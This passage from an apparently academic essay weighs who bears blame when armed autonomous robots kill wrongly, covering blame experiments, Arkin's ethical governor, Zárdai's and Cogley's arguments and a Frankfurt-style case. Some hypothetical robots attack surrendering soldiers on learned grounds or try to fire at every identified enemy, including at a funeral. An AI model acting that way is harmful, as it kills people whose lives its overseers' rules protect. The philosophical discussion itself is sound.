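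The evidence is mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites two sets of experiments on automated driving. In one, a person and a machine drove as a team, and participants blamed the machine less when both had made mistakes. In the other, participants blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. The results may depend on exactly what participants compare, so a single figure for how much blame a robot would receive is unlikely.

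None of these results shows that the blame is deserved. Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, proposed that people blame an AI system because they think it can have a guilty state of mind. In their scenario, an AI risks poisoning people by using a new fertiliser. If their hypothesis is right, the blame is only as reasonable as that belief. Participants who think the system knew about the danger and ignored it may be wrong, however many of them agree.

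### A way for people to escape

The experiments bear on the practical objection that blaming robots lets people avoid blame. Hellström is right that an officer's responsibility doesn't have to shrink when a robot gets some. But the participants in the last study by Meier and colleagues treated blame partly as a fixed amount to divide. If judges and voters do the same, an army could protect its officers by persuading people that the robot was responsible.

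The effect could also reduce the families' compensation. If a jury gives the aircraft 40% of the fault, the manufacturer 35% and the army 25%, and each pays only for its own share, nobody pays the aircraft's 40%. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* tests how mock jurors divide fault when they can blame an AI and when they can't. In earlier research it cites, people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines, but expected the developers to pay more.

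According to the Australian Army Research Centre, pessimists about military AI also think that soldiers who can blame their equipment will have less incentive to prevent mistakes. A related fear is "moral deskilling", in which people gradually lose the ability to make ethical decisions because machines make so many of them. The Future of Life Institute reports that Asaro has since expressed a similar worry about states, which might be harder to hold accountable under international law if they could blame their systems.

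Hellström's remedy is to learn what makes people blame robots and design the robots accordingly. An army could make them look less human and have them explain their decisions. Arkin's group designed the governor to explain the robot's decisions, but the group also used words such as "guilt" and "conscience", which may encourage people to see the robot as a wrongdoer.

### Responsible machines that nobody should build

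Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, argues that an army would do wrong whichever kind of autonomous robot it built. A robot without abilities very like a human's can't make moral judgements as people do, and nobody can properly hold it responsible or punish it. A robot with those abilities could be responsible, but it would also have its own values, and Zárdai thinks it would be cruel to create such a being only to send it out to kill and be killed.

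He doesn't argue that a robot can't be responsible because its program determines what it does, and he relies here on a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Black is about to shoot Jones. Without Black's knowledge, scientists have put a chip in his brain that would make him shoot if he changed his mind. He doesn't, so the chip does nothing and he shoots Jones for his own reasons. Black could not have avoided shooting, but he still seems responsible for it. If so, a robot might also be responsible for something it was bound to do.

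Cogley's robot is supposed to fall between Zárdai's two kinds. It responds to moral criticism but has no sense of pain and no interests outside its work, so Cogley thinks an army could send it to war without wronging it. Zárdai's argument rules out such a robot because he assumes that a machine with all the other abilities needed for responsibility would also be conscious. He argues that many human abilities involve experience, such as sharing someone's joy or grief.

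Whether an armed robot can bear restricted responsibility depends heavily on whether blame requires consciousness. If it does, any robot we could fairly blame would also be one we could wrong, and using it as a weapon would be hard to justify. If a robot can instead understand moral reasons without experiencing anything, an army might be able to build one that was partly responsible and had no claim to protection.

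A robot with Arkin's governor is clearly of Zárdai's first kind. But we don't expect a missile to be responsible for what it hits, so whether an army may use the robot depends instead on whether the people who use it can be held responsible for what it does, and whether somebody must be held responsible for every death.

### Fixed rules and the ability to change

Arkin fixed the governor's rules so that the robot couldn't drift from them, but this also makes the robot a poor candidate for responsibility under most of these proposals. Hellström treats learning as most important, Cogley wants a robot to change how it evaluates actions, and Asaro suggests that a full moral agent might have to evaluate its own ethical system. As a robot becomes more able to do these things, its operator knows less about what she is accepting responsibility for.

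Cogley imagines a robot that recognises the white flags of a column of enemy soldiers but attacks anyway, because it knows that other enemy soldiers recently pretended to surrender and then opened fire, causing heavy losses. This robot has learned from experience, and a person could understand and condemn its reason for attacking. It is a much better candidate for blame than the aircraft at the trench. But a governor with a working rule about surrender would have blocked the attack and saved the soldiers.

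Cogley would object that a governor can't learn from its mistakes. He thinks it would be wrong to send a robot without machine guilt among innocent people, because it will inevitably make errors. This is a good reason to require some way of correcting errors, but the correction doesn't have to happen inside the robot. Once investigators find the fault at the trench, engineers can retrain the classifier, test it and install it in every aircraft. They are also less likely than a robot in battle to learn the wrong lesson from one false surrender.

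A compromise would be to let the part of the robot that proposes attacks learn, while keeping the governor's rules fixed. The table compares the three arrangements.

| Design | What the operator can know before launch | What criticism can change | Who might answer for a wrongful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed governor and a controller that doesn't learn | The rules, and how the robot did in tests | Nothing, until people correct the software | Only people |
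| Fixed governor and a controller that learns | The rules, but not which attacks the controller will propose | Which attacks the controller proposes | People, and possibly the robot within the limits of the rules |
| Robot that revises its own rules | Neither the future rules nor the attacks | Both | The robot is the strongest candidate, but people chose to send it |

In the compromise, the governor resembles the chip in Frankfurt's story, except that it would prevent a killing instead of causing one. If the controller held fire near a hospital because it had learned to value the patients' lives, the governor would have nothing to block. The robot could not have bombed the hospital, but any credit for sparing it could still belong to the controller. So fixed rules leave room for responsibility, but only for the choices the rules leave open, such as whether to bomb a convoy at once or wait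 until a taxi has moved away from it.

Arkin's prototype bore no such responsibility. Its controller tried to attack every enemy it identified, and only the governor stopped it from firing at the funeral.
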